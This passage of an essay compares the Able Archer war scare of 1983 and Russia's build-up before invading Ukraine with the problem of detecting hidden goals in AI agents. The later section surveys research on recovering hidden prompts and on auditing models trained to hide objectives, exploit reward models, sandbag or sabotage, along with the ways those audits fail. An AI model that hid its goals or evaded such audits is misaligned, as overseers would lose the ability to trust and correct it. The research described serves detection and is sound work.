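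Miles argued that there was no war scare. He pointed out that the claim of a near-war relies heavily on Gordievsky, and that nobody has found the telegram about American bases in the archives. A month before the exercise, the head of KGB foreign intelligence told East German officials that the most basic decisions about RYAN had not yet been made. Soviet leaders were very unlikely to have started a nuclear war based on a research project that was still unfinished.

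Warsaw Pact intelligence also knew a lot about Able Archer. East German officers had an accurate outline of the scenario before the exercise began. They wrote that the nuclear escalation served the purposes of the exercise and did not reflect NATO's view of the real situation. The Czechoslovak military report written afterwards devoted little more than a page to Able Archer. Rainer Rupp, an East German spy at NATO headquarters, reported no sign that NATO was preparing for war.

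A Soviet general staff officer later recalled that his colleagues listened to NATO's nuclear communications and believed they would recognise an order to release weapons. If they were right, such an order was a much better indicator than troop flights or dummy warheads, because a real one would accompany an attack but not an exercise. Like the evacuation of Soviet families in 1973, it could outweigh many signs that fit either.

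Miles found no sign that the Politburo, the Soviet Union's highest political body, discussed the danger. It had held an emergency meeting in September after a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner, but its first meeting after Able Archer dealt only with domestic matters. Andropov was seriously ill, so he might have discussed the exercise from his sickbed. But his bodyguards remembered no emergency visits, and several officials he would probably have consulted later denied there had been a war scare.

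The alert is harder to explain. Miles thought it was partly meant to show that the Soviet Union was ready to respond to any provocation. The board noted that Soviet commanders had ordered many of the steps to be carried out in secret. Secrecy fits a real precaution better than a demonstration, though armed forces keep many routine measures secret too.

The two accounts also differ on when the alert ended. Miles dated its end to 9 November, just as the exercise moved to the use of nuclear weapons, and argued that frightened commanders would not have relaxed then. The board said only that the alert had evidently ended by 11 November. If it lasted until then, one of Miles's best arguments fails.

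A Soviet General Staff journal published an article in February 1984 saying that NATO's exercises the year before had been hard to tell apart from preparations for a large attack. The National Security Archive cited the article as evidence of real fear and suggested that it was not propaganda for foreign readers. That is probably right, since the journal was confidential. But the article discussed the whole year's exercises, and officers may also exaggerate a threat when writing for their own side.

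The evidence that Soviet leaders expected a nuclear attack during Able Archer is therefore weak. The evidence that some air units made unusual preparations, including nuclear ones, is much stronger. A local commander could have misread NATO's next move even if the Politburo was calm. Important Soviet and Western records remain secret, so nobody can yet say how likely such a mistake was.

### Precautions that look like preparations

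American analysts may also have been too confident in interpreting the Soviet alert. In May 1984 the intelligence agencies estimated that Soviet leaders saw no real danger of imminent conflict, reasoning that leaders who feared an attack would have put more than a few air units on alert. According to the State Department appendix containing Perroots's memorandum, the board objected that the analysts had never specified what a defensive Soviet alert would look like. Without that, they couldn't know how strongly the lack of wider preparations counted against a defensive alert.

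The board wanted the analysts to give the president several explanations of the alert and the risk of being wrong about each. It did not claim that they should have reached the opposite conclusion. A 10% chance that Soviet forces had feared an attack would have justified changing the next exercise, even if propaganda was the more probable explanation. Perroots suggested moving the exercise away from the November holiday, because a halt in Soviet flying at that time would always have two possible explanations.

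Armed aircraft look much the same whether their crews intend to strike first or to strike back. According to Gordievsky, analysts in Moscow expected a Western attack to begin from a stage of alert that NATO called State Orange. American forces were simulating that stage when Perroots gave his advice. If he had recommended a real alert as a precaution, Soviet observers would have seen real preparations at the stage from which they expected an attack. The board called his decision "fortuitous, if ill-informed". Perroots wrote that he was not certain what he would have advised if he had known then what he learned later.

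## Russia's build-up before the invasion of Ukraine

Before invading Ukraine on 24 February 2022, Russia gathered about 150,000 troops around Ukraine, and anyone could watch much of the build-up online. The American and British governments predicted the invasion months ahead. Other governments, including Ukraine's under President Volodymyr Zelensky, studied the same troops and doubted that President Vladimir Putin would use them for a full invasion. The case therefore tests the last step of the argument about plans, which is whether observers who can see the evidence reach the correct conclusion in time.

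### What anyone could see

The first build-up came in spring 2021. *Intelligence warning in the Ukraine war, Autumn 2021* (Gustafson, Lomas and Wagner, 2024) cites Ukrainian estimates of up to 80,000 Russian troops near the border that April. Russia called it a surprise check of its forces. Most of the soldiers soon went home, but according to The Intercept (2022), some troops and equipment stayed behind, and American analysts realised that this would make the next mobilisation quicker.

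In September Russia held Zapad-21, a large exercise with Belarus. Russia suggested that up to 200,000 troops took part, a figure that Gustafson and colleagues considered grossly inflated. Some of the best-known units stayed in Belarus afterwards with large stocks of ammunition. This was more useful evidence than the exercise itself, which could explain why the troops had come but not why they stayed.

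By early November, Russia again had 90,000 troops near the border, as OPB's *Path to war in Ukraine was laid in months of plans, warnings* (2022) recounted. On 3 December the Washington Post published a declassified American document with satellite photographs. It put 70,000 troops in place and predicted as many as 175,000 for an offensive in early 2022. (The lower figure doesn't mean that troops had left. Such counts depend on which units and areas the analysts include.)

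Commercial satellite companies such as Maxar sold pictures of the camps, and people posted videos of the build-up on social media. Over time, the pictures showed the support units an army needs to sustain an invasion. On 28 January 2022, American officials revealed that Russia was setting up field hospitals and stockpiling blood near the border. Russia was also building temporary roads.

In February Russia began another exercise in Belarus, whose border is a short drive from Kyiv. In the middle of the month it announced that some units around Ukraine were returning to base, but American officials said it had recently added as many as 7,000 troops. The exercise was due to end on 20 February, but that day Belarus announced that the Russian troops would stay.

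### What came from secret sources

Photographs of military camps can't show what a government plans to do with the troops there. *Out of the Shadows* (Jones, 2026), a study for the US Army War College, describes a briefing that President Joe Biden received in mid-October 2021, more than four months before the invasion. His advisers combined satellite pictures with intercepted communications and reports from human sources. They told him that Russia planned to attack on several fronts in winter, when frozen ground favours tanks. Two forces would come from the north and take Kyiv within days, and Russian military intelligence would eliminate Zelensky and install a friendly government.

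On 12 January 2022, CIA director William Burns warned Zelensky more specifically that Russia intended to seize Hostomel airport, northwest of Kyiv, and fly in troops to capture the capital. Russian airborne forces attacked the airport on the first day of the war. On 3 February, American officials described a Russian plan to film a fake Ukrainian atrocity, with corpses and actors playing mourners, as a pretext for invading.

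Officials have not said publicly which source supplied each detail. Satellite images could not have shown plans to make a film or seize an airport, so these details probably came from intercepts or people. The same kinds of sources may have revealed changes in Russian spending. Avril Haines, Biden's director of national intelligence, recalled sharp increases in Russian funding for military contingencies and reserve forces, while the pandemic response was underfunded. Hot Air (2022) reprinted her remarks from the Washington Post.

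Jones relied on unclassified Western sources, including a Guardian investigation from February 2026. Much of his account consists of officials' memories of a prediction that came true, and they may remember being more certain than they were. However, American officials made several of their main claims public before the invasion, including the offensive on several fronts, so they can't have invented those afterwards.

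### Signals, indices and bluffs

The political scientist Robert Jervis distinguished signals from indices in *The Logic of Images in International Relations* (1970). A signal, in his sense, is a statement or gesture whose meaning rests on a shared understanding, such as a promise or a diplomatic note. (Wohlstetter, writing about Pearl Harbor, had used the same word for any clue to the enemy's real plan.) An honest government and a lying one can both easily send the same signal. An index is something that observers believe is hard to fake because it is tied to what a state can do or intends to do.

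In January, Russia's foreign minister, Sergey Lavrov, dismissed talk of an invasion as "hysteria" (Michigan Public, 2022). This signal was almost worthless as evidence because he would have said the same whether or not Russia meant to invade. Stored blood is a better index of Russia's intentions, because red blood cells last only about six weeks in a refrigerator and an army on exercise has little use for large quantities of them.

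Jervis also recognised that a state can manipulate an index once it knows that others rely on it. This was a serious problem in Ukraine because the main alternative explanation for the build-up was a bluff. An army on exercise has no reason to make preparations that only an attack would need, but a government that wants to frighten its neighbour may send field hospitals and blood because foreign analysts are looking for them. *Ukraine and Intelligence Prebuttal*, from the Royal United Services Institute in London, acknowledged that the build-up could have been either part of a diplomatic war of nerves or preparation for a full invasion.

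A bluff works only if the target notices it, though, so a bluffer gains nothing from preparations that stay hidden. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 40% chance of an attack and a 60% chance of a bluff. Massed tanks are about equally likely in both cases, so counting more of them barely changes these odds. If secret spending on reserves is four times as likely before an attack as during a bluff, discovering it raises the chance of an attack to about 73%. This is a good reason to give the hidden budget and the plan for Hostomel more weight than another thousand vehicles. Such hidden evidence is weaker if the bluffer knows foreign spies are reading its documents and plants some for them to find.

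### Who believed the warning

Biden shared some of the intelligence with the leaders of Britain, France, Germany and Italy at the end of October. Only the British prime minister found an invasion plausible. In mid-November Haines briefed NATO's ambassadors in Brussels. According to Jones, Britain, Canada and the three Baltic states accepted her assessment, while French and German officials thought Russia would struggle to occupy Ukraine with the troops it had. *‘Only Brits and Balts were onboard’* (2022), the Lithuanian broadcaster LRT's summary of the Washington Post's reporting, lists only Britain and the Baltic states as convinced.

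Some allies distrusted American intelligence because it had been wrong about Iraq's weapons in 2003 and because the United States wouldn't share most of its raw evidence, in case a leak exposed the source. Zelensky also complained about this secrecy. Someone who has seen an intercepted order can reasonably give an invasion a different probability from someone who has only heard that the order exists, even if they agree on everything else.

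French military intelligence had followed the build-up closely since Zapad-21. Its analysts thought that conquering Ukraine would have a "monstrous cost", as the head of the French armed forces later put it, and that Russia had other options. They expected Russia to wait for better weather before any attack, and changed their minds only on the evening before the invasion. The head of German foreign intelligence, Bruno Kahl, said in January that Russia was ready to attack but had not yet decided to. He was in Kyiv when the invasion began, and German special forces reportedly had to get him out.

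Zelensky also had to consider the warnings' damage to Ukraine's economy, estimated at more than $15 billion, and he feared that a full mobilisation would give Russia an excuse to attack. His military intelligence chief, Kyrylo Budanov, largely agreed with the Americans and in November publicly predicted an attack in January or February. But Ukraine's planners expected the main attack in the east, where Ukraine had been fighting since 2014. They thought the Russian troops north of Kyiv were a diversion, because the force looked too small to surround the city and the ground there was poor for an offensive.

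After a month of briefings, the NATO allies still disagreed about the evidence but agreed to start planning in case the Americans were right. Even governments that thought war unlikely could accept this, because planning unnecessarily would do much less harm than being unprepared for a war.

### Sound arguments about a bad plan

Several of the doubters' premises were correct. Russia failed to take Kyiv, and its force was too small to occupy a country that resisted. By August 2023 American officials put Russian losses at about 300,000 dead and wounded, including 120,000 dead. The French had argued, in effect, that Putin wouldn't invade because the plan would fail with terrible losses. Their military judgment was good, but their conclusion that he wouldn't invade depended on his sharing it.

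Gustafson and colleagues called this mistake mirror imaging, which means assuming an opponent reasons as you would. Programs that infer a convoy's destination can produce the same error, because they are built on the assumption that drivers choose efficient routes. If the bridge to the port has collapsed, an observer who knows this will rule out the port, but a driver who doesn't know will still head for it. The observer needs the map the driver is using, including its errors.

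Putin badly misjudged Ukraine. In July 2021 he published an essay arguing that Russians and Ukrainians were one people, and Russian planners assumed that Ukraine would put up little resistance. Gustafson and colleagues inferred that Russia's intelligence services supported his view instead of correcting it, since officials had good reason to fear the consequences of contradicting him. Those who doubted that Russia would invade could have given the essay much more weight. Words alone were a weak guide to whether he would attack, but a leader who believed the essay's argument would expect an invasion to be easy.

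The Americans correctly predicted that Russia would invade but expected Kyiv to fall within days. The head of the US Defense Intelligence Agency later admitted that he had been wrong to question Ukraine's will to fight. This error may have helped the Americans predict the invasion, since an invasion looks more likely to someone who expects it to succeed. French analysts better understood the losses the war would bring but did not expect it to happen.

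Ukrainian planners similarly doubted that Russia's northern force could capture Kyiv, and it proved unable to. But because they treated the force as a diversion, Russian troops outnumbered Ukrainian troops twelve to one north of the capital when the war began.

### What the Russian soldiers were told

American analysts were puzzled to find that Russian field commanders hadn't received the plans they were supposed to carry out. Troops arriving near the border didn't understand that they were probably about to fight. This evidence was ambiguous because Russia might have been bluffing and had no orders to give, or it might have been withholding orders to preserve surprise, as Egypt did in 1973.

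Moscow also kept the decision from much of its own government, and the invasion surprised some Russian officials. Soldiers heard that they were going to remove a gang of drug addicts and neo-Nazis from power and that Ukrainians would welcome them. According to Ukrainian reports, some soldiers had packed dress uniforms for a victory parade.

RUSI's *Preliminary Lessons in Conventional Warfighting from Russia’s Invasion of Ukraine* gives the clearest account of how secrecy harmed Russia's own forces. The deception largely worked, keeping Ukrainian forces away from Kyiv and producing the twelve-to-one advantage. But secrecy also left Russian units unprepared to use that advantage. Russia planned to complete the invasion in ten days and had no alternative ready if speed failed. RUSI based the study on data from the Ukrainian General Staff, much of it still secret, and asked readers to treat the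 study as testimony.

Other failures fit this account. The Russian army had supplies for about four days of fighting. Many of its secure radios worked badly, so soldiers used mobile phones and unencrypted radio, which the Ukrainians easily intercepted. Russian fire destroyed phone masts that the army's secure phones needed. More preparation might have revealed some of these problems, although corruption and poor training also contributed.

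Egypt had also told most of its soldiers about the attack only at the last moment, but they had rehearsed the canal crossing for years. Many of the Russian soldiers were not warned about the invasion and had not rehearsed it.

Secrecy can also protect a bad plan from criticism. An officer who had known about the invasion might have asked what would happen if the Ukrainians fought back, though it isn't clear that anyone could safely have told Putin the answer. On 21 February he humiliated the head of his foreign intelligence service on television for hesitating over the much smaller question of whether to recognise two breakaway regions of Ukraine. Hiding a plan from the people who must carry it out may therefore make the plan worse, whereas encrypting a message doesn't make the message worse.

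### Secrets and mysteries

Joseph Nye, a political scientist who had chaired the US National Intelligence Council, distinguished secrets from mysteries in *Peering into the Future* (1994). A secret is a fact that a spy could steal or a sensor could detect, such as how many missiles a country has. A mystery is a question that nobody can answer yet. Nye's example was whether President Boris Yeltsin would be able to control Russian inflation a year later, which Yeltsin himself didn't know.

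The original text of an encrypted message already exists, and a codebreaker who recovers it has finished. Russia's plan for Hostomel was a secret of this kind. Whether Putin would order the attack may have remained a mystery for much longer, with no answer to find until he decided. American officials' statements show how hard it was to tell whether he had. Burns left Moscow in early November believing that Putin had already decided to invade. In December Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, said that the intelligence showed no decision yet. Biden first said on 18 February that he was convinced Putin had decided.

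All three may have reported honestly what they knew. A leader can strongly favour a war, order every preparation for it and still be able to stop. Estonia's foreign intelligence service reported that Russian forces would be ready from the second half of February, and that an attack would then need only a political decision. A leader can give the order to attack a few hours before the fighting starts.

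A stolen war plan also leaves an observer uncertain, because armed forces write many plans that nobody expects to use. Between the world wars, American officers prepared War Plan Red for a war against the British Empire, but a British spy who stole it would have learned very little about what the United States intended. A leader who is still undecided has no intention to attack for anyone to discover, so an observer can only estimate what the leader will decide.

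American officials thought an attack likely on 20 January, then on about 16 February, then before the Winter Olympics ended on 20 February. The first two dates passed without an attack, and the invasion began only days after the third. Publishing the estimates may have affected the timing. Antony Blinken, the secretary of state, believed that the United States had delayed the invasion by exposing Russian plans. He may be right, but the dates would also have been missed if the analysts had simply guessed wrong.

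### Can anyone know a state's intentions?

The political scientist Sebastian Rosato argues in *The Inscrutable Intentions of Great Powers* (2015) that great powers can almost never be confident about one another's intentions. He reasons that intentions exist in the minds of a few leaders, who have strong reasons to hide or misrepresent them. Outsiders therefore have to rely on indirect evidence, such as a state's ideology, weapons or treaties, and peaceful and aggressive states can look alike in all of these. Even if a government learned a rival's intentions today, the rival could later change its mind or get a new leader.

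The months before the invasion seem to support him. Experienced governments, many of them close allies, saw the same Russian build-up and disagreed about its purpose. The Americans had unusually good access to Russian leaders' plans, but for most of that winter they still couldn't say whether Putin had decided to invade.

Andrew Kydd, one of several scholars who answered Rosato, had already described how states can learn about one another in *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations* (2005). In his model, a state can show that it wants peace by taking a step that an aggressive state would be unwilling to take, such as giving up weapons needed for an attack. The other side may never be certain, but it can become confident enough to cooperate.

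If Russia was bluffing in February 2022, it could have shown this by sending its supporting units and ammunition home, and still claimed a diplomatic success. A government planning to attack would have lost its chance to do so that winter by taking the same step. Russia instead announced a withdrawal and sent more troops. The false announcement was good evidence that it planned to attack, since a government that only wanted to frighten Ukraine had little reason to pretend that the threat was shrinking.

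Rosato mainly asked whether a state can be sure that a rival is peaceful. This is much harder to establish than an approaching attack, because it requires confidence about everything the rival might do for years. To predict the invasion of Ukraine, analysts only had to judge whether one army would attack that winter. They were never certain, but a government doesn't need certainty to move its aircraft or order more ammunition. Rosato's argument, though strong against claims to know what a state will want in ten years, is much weaker against a warning that an attack is probable within months.

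### What the warning changed

Burns told Putin in November that the United States was watching the build-up and described the consequences of an invasion. Putin then knew he could not surprise Washington, but he continued. He may have expected little more than the mild response that followed the annexation of Crimea in 2014. Biden had also ruled out fighting Russia in Ukraine, so he could threaten only sanctions, more weapons for Ukraine and a stronger NATO presence nearby. The convoy's enemy already had an assassin and needed only to learn where it was going, whereas the United States knew Putin's plan but had decided not to use force to stop it.

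As Jones pointed out, each disclosure also gave Russia a chance to improve its security, because it revealed a person or organisation that the United States was spying on. Officials could partly hide their secret sources by pointing to commercial satellite pictures of the troops, much as the British had used cover flights to hide the breaking of Enigma, but those pictures could not explain the warning about the fake film.

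Sanctions and weapons came mostly too late to affect Putin's decision. The Cipher Brief, an American security publication, argued that governments had early, correct warnings but responded late and badly. The most important sanctions took effect, and lethal aid increased substantially, only after Russian troops had crossed the border. This criticism is fair, but it leaves out some of what governments did before the invasion. Britain sent anti-tank missiles that proved important in the first weeks, and American specialists helped Ukraine search its transport and military networks for Russian malware. The allies had also prepared a joint response, although several of them didn't expect an invasion.

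Ukraine's forces also made some preparations, despite Zelensky's doubts. They dispersed their ammunition, aircraft and air defences before the strikes began. Russia struck 75% of Ukraine's fixed defence sites in the first 48 hours, but most of what the Ukrainians had dispersed escaped the first wave.

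## Language models with public weights and private goals

No analyst could look inside Putin's mind for his decision, but an opponent can come much closer to doing this with an AI agent that runs on an open-weight model. Anyone can download the model's weights, run an identical copy as often as they like, and look at every number the copy calculates. How much this reveals depends on whether the owner wrote the agent's goal in a private instruction or someone trained it into the weights.

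### An instruction as a key

*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes six AI agents that twenty researchers spent two weeks trying to mislead or break. Four of the agents ran on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model. The software around the model kept each agent's personality and operating instructions in text files and added them to the model's input before every response. An owner could therefore give an agent a new purpose by editing a file, without changing the model.

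A language model with public weights and a private goal is close to the arrangement Kerckhoffs recommended. The model's architecture and weights are the public method, and the developer could also publish the training data without revealing what any particular owner wants. Like a key, the owner's instruction is short, separate from the method and easy to replace.

An agent's private instruction is a much weaker secret than a cipher key because it has to describe something the owner wants. A cipher key is random, so a spy who knows its user well has no better chance of guessing it than a stranger. If an opponent can list 1,000 likely goals, the instruction is about as hard to guess as a ten-bit key, whereas experts recommended 75-bit keys for businesses in 1996. An agent may also reveal its instruction in conversation. Some of the agents that Shapira and colleagues tested obeyed people other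 than their owners and disclosed sensitive information to them.

### Testing guesses against the agent's answers

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, after calculating a probability for every possible next token. An opponent with the weights can put a guessed instruction in front of a question and calculate how probable the agent's actual answer would have been. This is P(E | M) in Shannon's formula, with the instruction as the message and the answer as the ciphertext. To compare two guesses, A and B, the opponent calculates

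log P(answer | A) − log P(answer | B)

for each answer and adds up the results.

A single answer may reveal very little about whether the owner has told the agent to harm its users. If each answer is 1.2 times as likely with that instruction as without it, 30 independent answers give a likelihood ratio of 1.2^30, or about 237 to one. That would raise the estimated probability of the instruction from 1% to about 71%.

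An opponent with a model's weights can calculate how likely an answer is under different instructions. This is a version of the rerunning attack on a planner's software, and the model's random choice of words doesn't prevent it. The lorry driver's coin toss hid the warehouse because it made each gate equally likely for both destinations, but a model's answer is usually more likely under some instructions than others.

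Amram (2026), in *Base Models Can Detect Hidden Intentions that Prompted Classifiers Miss*, tried this on Olmo 3, an open model with 7 billion weights. In a hidden instruction, Amram gave the model a secret desire to harm the user, but told it that it had no opportunity to do so and should be helpful and honest. The model then answered questions about 300 everyday dilemmas, such as what to do when a cashier gives too much change. Amram removed any answers that looked harmful or unusual, and could find no sign of the intention in the rest.

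The model's probabilities still revealed the instruction. When Amram scored the answers with the same model and the exact wording of six possible instructions, ten answers were enough to identify the right instruction. An opponent usually won't know the exact wording, so Amram also scored the answers using rough descriptions of the instructions and a base model (the version of Olmo before its training as an assistant). This method chose the right instruction 50% of the time after ten answers and 56% after thirty, compared with 17% for random guessing.

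In a simpler test, Amram compared 30 answers from the model with the secret desire and 30 from a model with no special instruction. The base model's scores distinguished the two sets 94% of the time. Asking a model directly which assistant had written the answers didn't work. GPT-4.1 would have ranked the two sets correctly 48% of the time, and Olmo itself only 36%, so Olmo's probabilities contained evidence that was missing from its direct answers.

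This result matters for premise 1, that a plan has effects only through actions. The model had done nothing harmful, but the instruction had already changed the wording of its ordinary answers. An instruction can affect everything a model writes, unlike a general's plan for next month, which needn't affect his everyday behavior.

A partly correct guess may also help an opponent, as with a weak cipher. Amram told one model to love owls and another to love trains, then had both continue lists of numbers. A description of an assistant that loves owls separated 30 lists from each model 91% of the time. A description of one that loves birds did so 85% of the time, and one that loves animals about 72%. With ordinary text, however, the broader descriptions worked about as well as the specific one, so an opponent could not use them to narrow down the guess.

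Vague guesses also produced false alarms. A description of an assistant with "a hidden intention" picked out the owl-lover as well as it did the secretly harmful model, because it mostly detected that the model had received some instruction. Amram also found that the base model's scores overstate the strength of the evidence, so an opponent couldn't safely convert them into probabilities as in the example above.

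Publishing the weights helps the opponent, because Olmo was by far the best model at separating its own secretly harmful answers from its ordinary ones. Even with the exact instructions, the assistant version of Qwen, a different open model, separated them only 61% of the time. Qwen's base model did better, at 82%. Keeping the weights private would make the instruction harder to identify, but wouldn't make it safe.

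### Recovering an instruction without a list of guesses

An opponent who has no list of likely instructions can try to reconstruct the text directly. In *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions*, Nazir, Finlayson and colleagues (2025) trained a second model to recover the hidden prompt from the probabilities a target model calculates. It uses the probabilities for several tokens in a row because some parts of a prompt affect the answer only later.

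The method recovered 51% of hidden prompts word for word from Llama 2 Chat, an open-weight model, compared with 23% for the best earlier method. For requests to write computer code, it recovered 60%, up from 17%. But it recovered only 13% of prompts from a set of more varied conversations. It also did much worse on system messages, the standing instructions that tell an assistant how to behave. Even after extra training on 50 examples, its reconstructions scored only 51% for overlap with the true message on one set and 44% on another. The system-message scores are the relevant ones here because an agent's goal is more likely to be in a standing instruction than in a single request.

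Someone who only receives an agent's messages doesn't see its token probabilities. Suhail, Naidu and colleagues (2026), in *PTP*, tried to recover the prompt from the text of a single answer. They had a small Qwen model generate text, reversed it, and trained a new model to continue the reversed text. When given a reversed answer, the new model continues with a reversed guess at the prompt.

On short prompts of about 25 to 30 tokens, the method scored 65% for exact matches when the answers came from the Qwen model, and 17% when they came from Llama 2. This score probably counts matching tokens. It can't be the share of prompts recovered perfectly, because each of those would have 100% token overlap, so the average overlap for Qwen would be at least 65%, and it was 64%. Suhail and colleagues also reported that the reconstructed Llama prompts were 84% similar in meaning to the originals, but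 Nazir and colleagues had stopped using this kind of measure because nearly everything scores highly on it.

An opponent who can read the running agent's internal state has a much easier task. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (2025) reports recovering 100 prompts of 20 tokens each from the internal state of GPT-2 Small, an early language model, with every token correct. In *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026), the most thorough version of another method recovered 97.5% of the texts in one collection exactly. A private instruction is therefore hidden only from people without access to the machine that runs the agent. The same is true of a cipher, since an enemy who captures a machine with today's key in it can read today's messages.

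### The 2025 auditing game

A goal in the weights is not a key in Kerckhoffs's sense, because the owner can't withhold it when publishing the weights or replace it without retraining the model. Anyone who downloads the model also gets the goal, but they may be unable to find it among billions of numbers that mean nothing individually.

In March 2025 Samuel Marks, Johannes Treutlein and colleagues, mostly at the AI company Anthropic, tested whether people could find such a goal. For their paper, *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, they trained a model to exploit errors in reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training. They first trained it on invented documents describing these errors, such as a preference for recipes that contain chocolate. They then trained it to exploit some of the errors, and it also began to exploit others that appeared only in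 the documents. Finally, they trained it not to reveal the objective when asked.

Four teams investigated the model without knowing its objective. The three teams that had the weights and the training data found it. The fourth team, which could only send the model messages and read its replies, did not.

The successful teams tested the model's behaviour, searched its training data, and used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into features that people can often connect with a topic. Auditors used features related to errors in reward models to decide what to search for in the training data, where the invented documents described the objective in plain English.

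The fourth team had neither the weights nor the training data, which is the most likely reason it failed. But with only one such team, the game can't show which of the two mattered more. This matters for open-weight models because developers often publish the weights without the data, so an opponent would have more access than the fourth team but less than the other three.

### Audits of larger sets of models

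To allow many more tests, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 models for *AuditBench*. Each had one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and additional training made the models less likely to admit it. The auditor, an AI agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5 (a small Anthropic model), investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools.

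With ordinary conversation alone, the auditor succeeded in 35.5% of attempts. Its best tool raised this to 58.0%. The tool generated many different openings for the target model to continue as plain text, outside the usual chat format. Anyone with the weights can do this, whereas a chat service usually doesn't allow it. Both figures are generous because the auditor could make ten guesses and succeeded if any was right.

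Tools that examined the models' internal activity helped in some cases, but the best tool overall was not one of them. On one set of models that opposed AI regulation, conversation revealed the behaviour in 1 of 16 attempts, and a sparse autoencoder raised this to 8. In another case, a model was cheating on programming tests, and a sparse autoencoder found features about the format of programming problems. This was a good clue, but the auditor asked general questions about puzzles and missed the cheating, much as the Israeli analysts in 1973 reached the wrong conclusion despite having useful evidence.

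Success depended heavily on how Sheshadri and colleagues trained the models. Averaged over all the tools, the success rate ranged from 51.3% for the easiest group of models to 22.2% for the hardest. Models that learned their behaviour from written descriptions were easier to audit than those that learned it from examples. The model in the 2025 game learned partly from written descriptions, so its goal may have been easier for the three successful teams to find than one acquired in some other way.

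Other tests support the same conclusion. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reported in July 2025 that an automated auditor had found 7 out of 10 implanted behaviours. *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (2026) describes planted objectives, including the promotion of an invented dessert, in two open-weight models. Features linked to these objectives were 5 to 22 times as active in text that showed the objective as in ordinary text, and suppressing the features made the behaviour disappear. This is good evidence that the objectives could be located inside the models, but the researchers already knew what they were looking for.

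*Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) reports that a method which retrains only a limited number of weights worked on all seven AuditBench models tested. The test included only models that clearly showed their supposed behaviour, and six of the 13 screened did not. When an auditor finds nothing in an AuditBench model, the behaviour may therefore sometimes be too weak to find.

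*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) set a stricter test with models that deliberately did badly on evaluations. To win, auditors had to be at least 90% confident that each guilty model was sandbagging and no more than 50% confident that any innocent one was, with clear evidence for each accusation. Sheshadri and colleagues reported that conversation alone wasn't enough to identify the guilty models. Amram cited a similar result from 2026, in which such audits mostly failed to find a secret loyalty that affected only a narrow range of behaviour.

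### Innocent models under suspicion

AuditBench can't measure false alarms properly, because all 56 of its models had a hidden behavior. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) describes an Anthropic experiment with three versions of Claude trained to sabotage work at the company and two harmless versions for comparison. The researchers made the saboteurs by instructing a model to sabotage its work, removing the instruction from the records, and training on what was left, which moved the goal from the instruction into the weights.

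An automated auditor produced about 2,100 test conversations for each model. A human researcher then had two hours to decide which models were saboteurs, and identified all five correctly. He put the probability of being a saboteur above 97% for each actual saboteur and below 50% for each harmless model. He still had some suspicions about the harmless models because they behaved worse than the versions of Claude that Anthropic sells.

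The automated auditor's overall report pointed to only one of the three saboteurs. The auditor had usually recognised sabotage in individual conversations, but it lost that evidence when it summarised thousands of them. The human found the evidence by reading the most suspicious conversations himself. The test was fairly easy because Treutlein and colleagues hadn't trained the saboteurs to hide what they were doing.

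An auditor that has to describe a model's secret may invent one. In *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026), an auditor read 50 answers from an ordinary Llama model that nobody had given a hidden behaviour. In 8%, 49% or 53% of its attempts, depending on the instruction given to the model, the auditor correctly concluded that there was nothing to find. With the instruction that led to the 8% result, the auditor usually accused the model of trying to keep users engaged.

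If hidden goals were rare, nearly all accusations would be wrong even at the best of these rates. Suppose one model in 100 has a hidden goal, and an auditor detects all such models but also accuses 47% of the models without one. Only about 2% of its accusations would be correct. A specific accusation would deserve more attention than one about user engagement, which could describe almost any commercial chatbot.

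### Does an agent carry its own key?

These audits could be failing only because their tools are poor. Some people argue that with good enough tools an inspection must succeed. Suppose an agent keeps its goal encrypted in memory. It can't act on the goal without decrypting it, so the key must be in its memory or somewhere it can reach. An inspector who can see everything can follow the agent to the key and read the goal.

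Nothing about the agent's future behaviour is secret in Shannon's strict sense, because someone with the weights, the instruction and the memory could in principle calculate how the agent would respond to any text. But even with Llama 2's vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about 10^90 possible texts of just 20 tokens. An inspector who has all the information may therefore never find the part that matters, like a codebreaker with too many keys to try.

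Also, no test works on every possible agent. Suppose a program could examine any agent and always report correctly whether it uses encryption. An agent could contain a copy of the program, run it on itself, and use encryption if and only if the answer was no. The program would then be wrong about that agent.

This proof has limited practical importance because it shows only that every test fails on some agent, and people may never build that agent. An inspector can also refuse to deal with any agent it can't understand, just as a border guard can turn away a locked case without proving that it contains a weapon. But this rule would currently exclude every large language model, because nobody yet understands one well enough.

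The argument also assumes that the agent already has the goal when it is inspected. But the agent may need information that hasn't arrived yet, as most of Egypt's soldiers did until the morning of the 1973 attack, or it may choose its goal later, depending on what happens.

### What cryptography can hide in a running program

Cryptography can separate an agent from its key. In homomorphic encryption, a computer works on encrypted data without being able to read it. Shannon's letter cipher can do this for addition, with numbers wrapping round at 26. The owner encrypts 5 with the key 9, which gives 14, and 7 with the key 20, which gives 27 and wraps round to 1. A stranger adds the two ciphertexts and returns 15. The owner subtracts both keys, 29 in all, and gets −14, which wraps round to 12, the sum of 5 and 7. The stranger has learned neither number.

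In 2009 Craig Gentry published the first scheme that could run any calculation on encrypted data. In principle, a company could use it to run an agent for someone else without being able to read the agent's instruction, memory or answers. But the answers come out encrypted, so if the agent is steering a drone, someone with the key has to decrypt each order before the drone can follow it. Encrypted computation can therefore hide an agent's reasoning from the company that runs it, but not its actions from people who see them. An inspector who could examine the key-holder's computer as well as the company's could read the reasoning too.

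Program obfuscation rewrites a program to hide how it works without changing its outputs. Boaz Barak and colleagues proved in 2001 that no method can do this perfectly for every program. A weaker standard requires only that, when two programs of the same size always give the same outputs, nobody can tell in a reasonable time which of them was obfuscated. In 2020 Aayush Jain, Huijia Lin and Amit Sahai showed how to meet this standard under well-studied mathematical assumptions.

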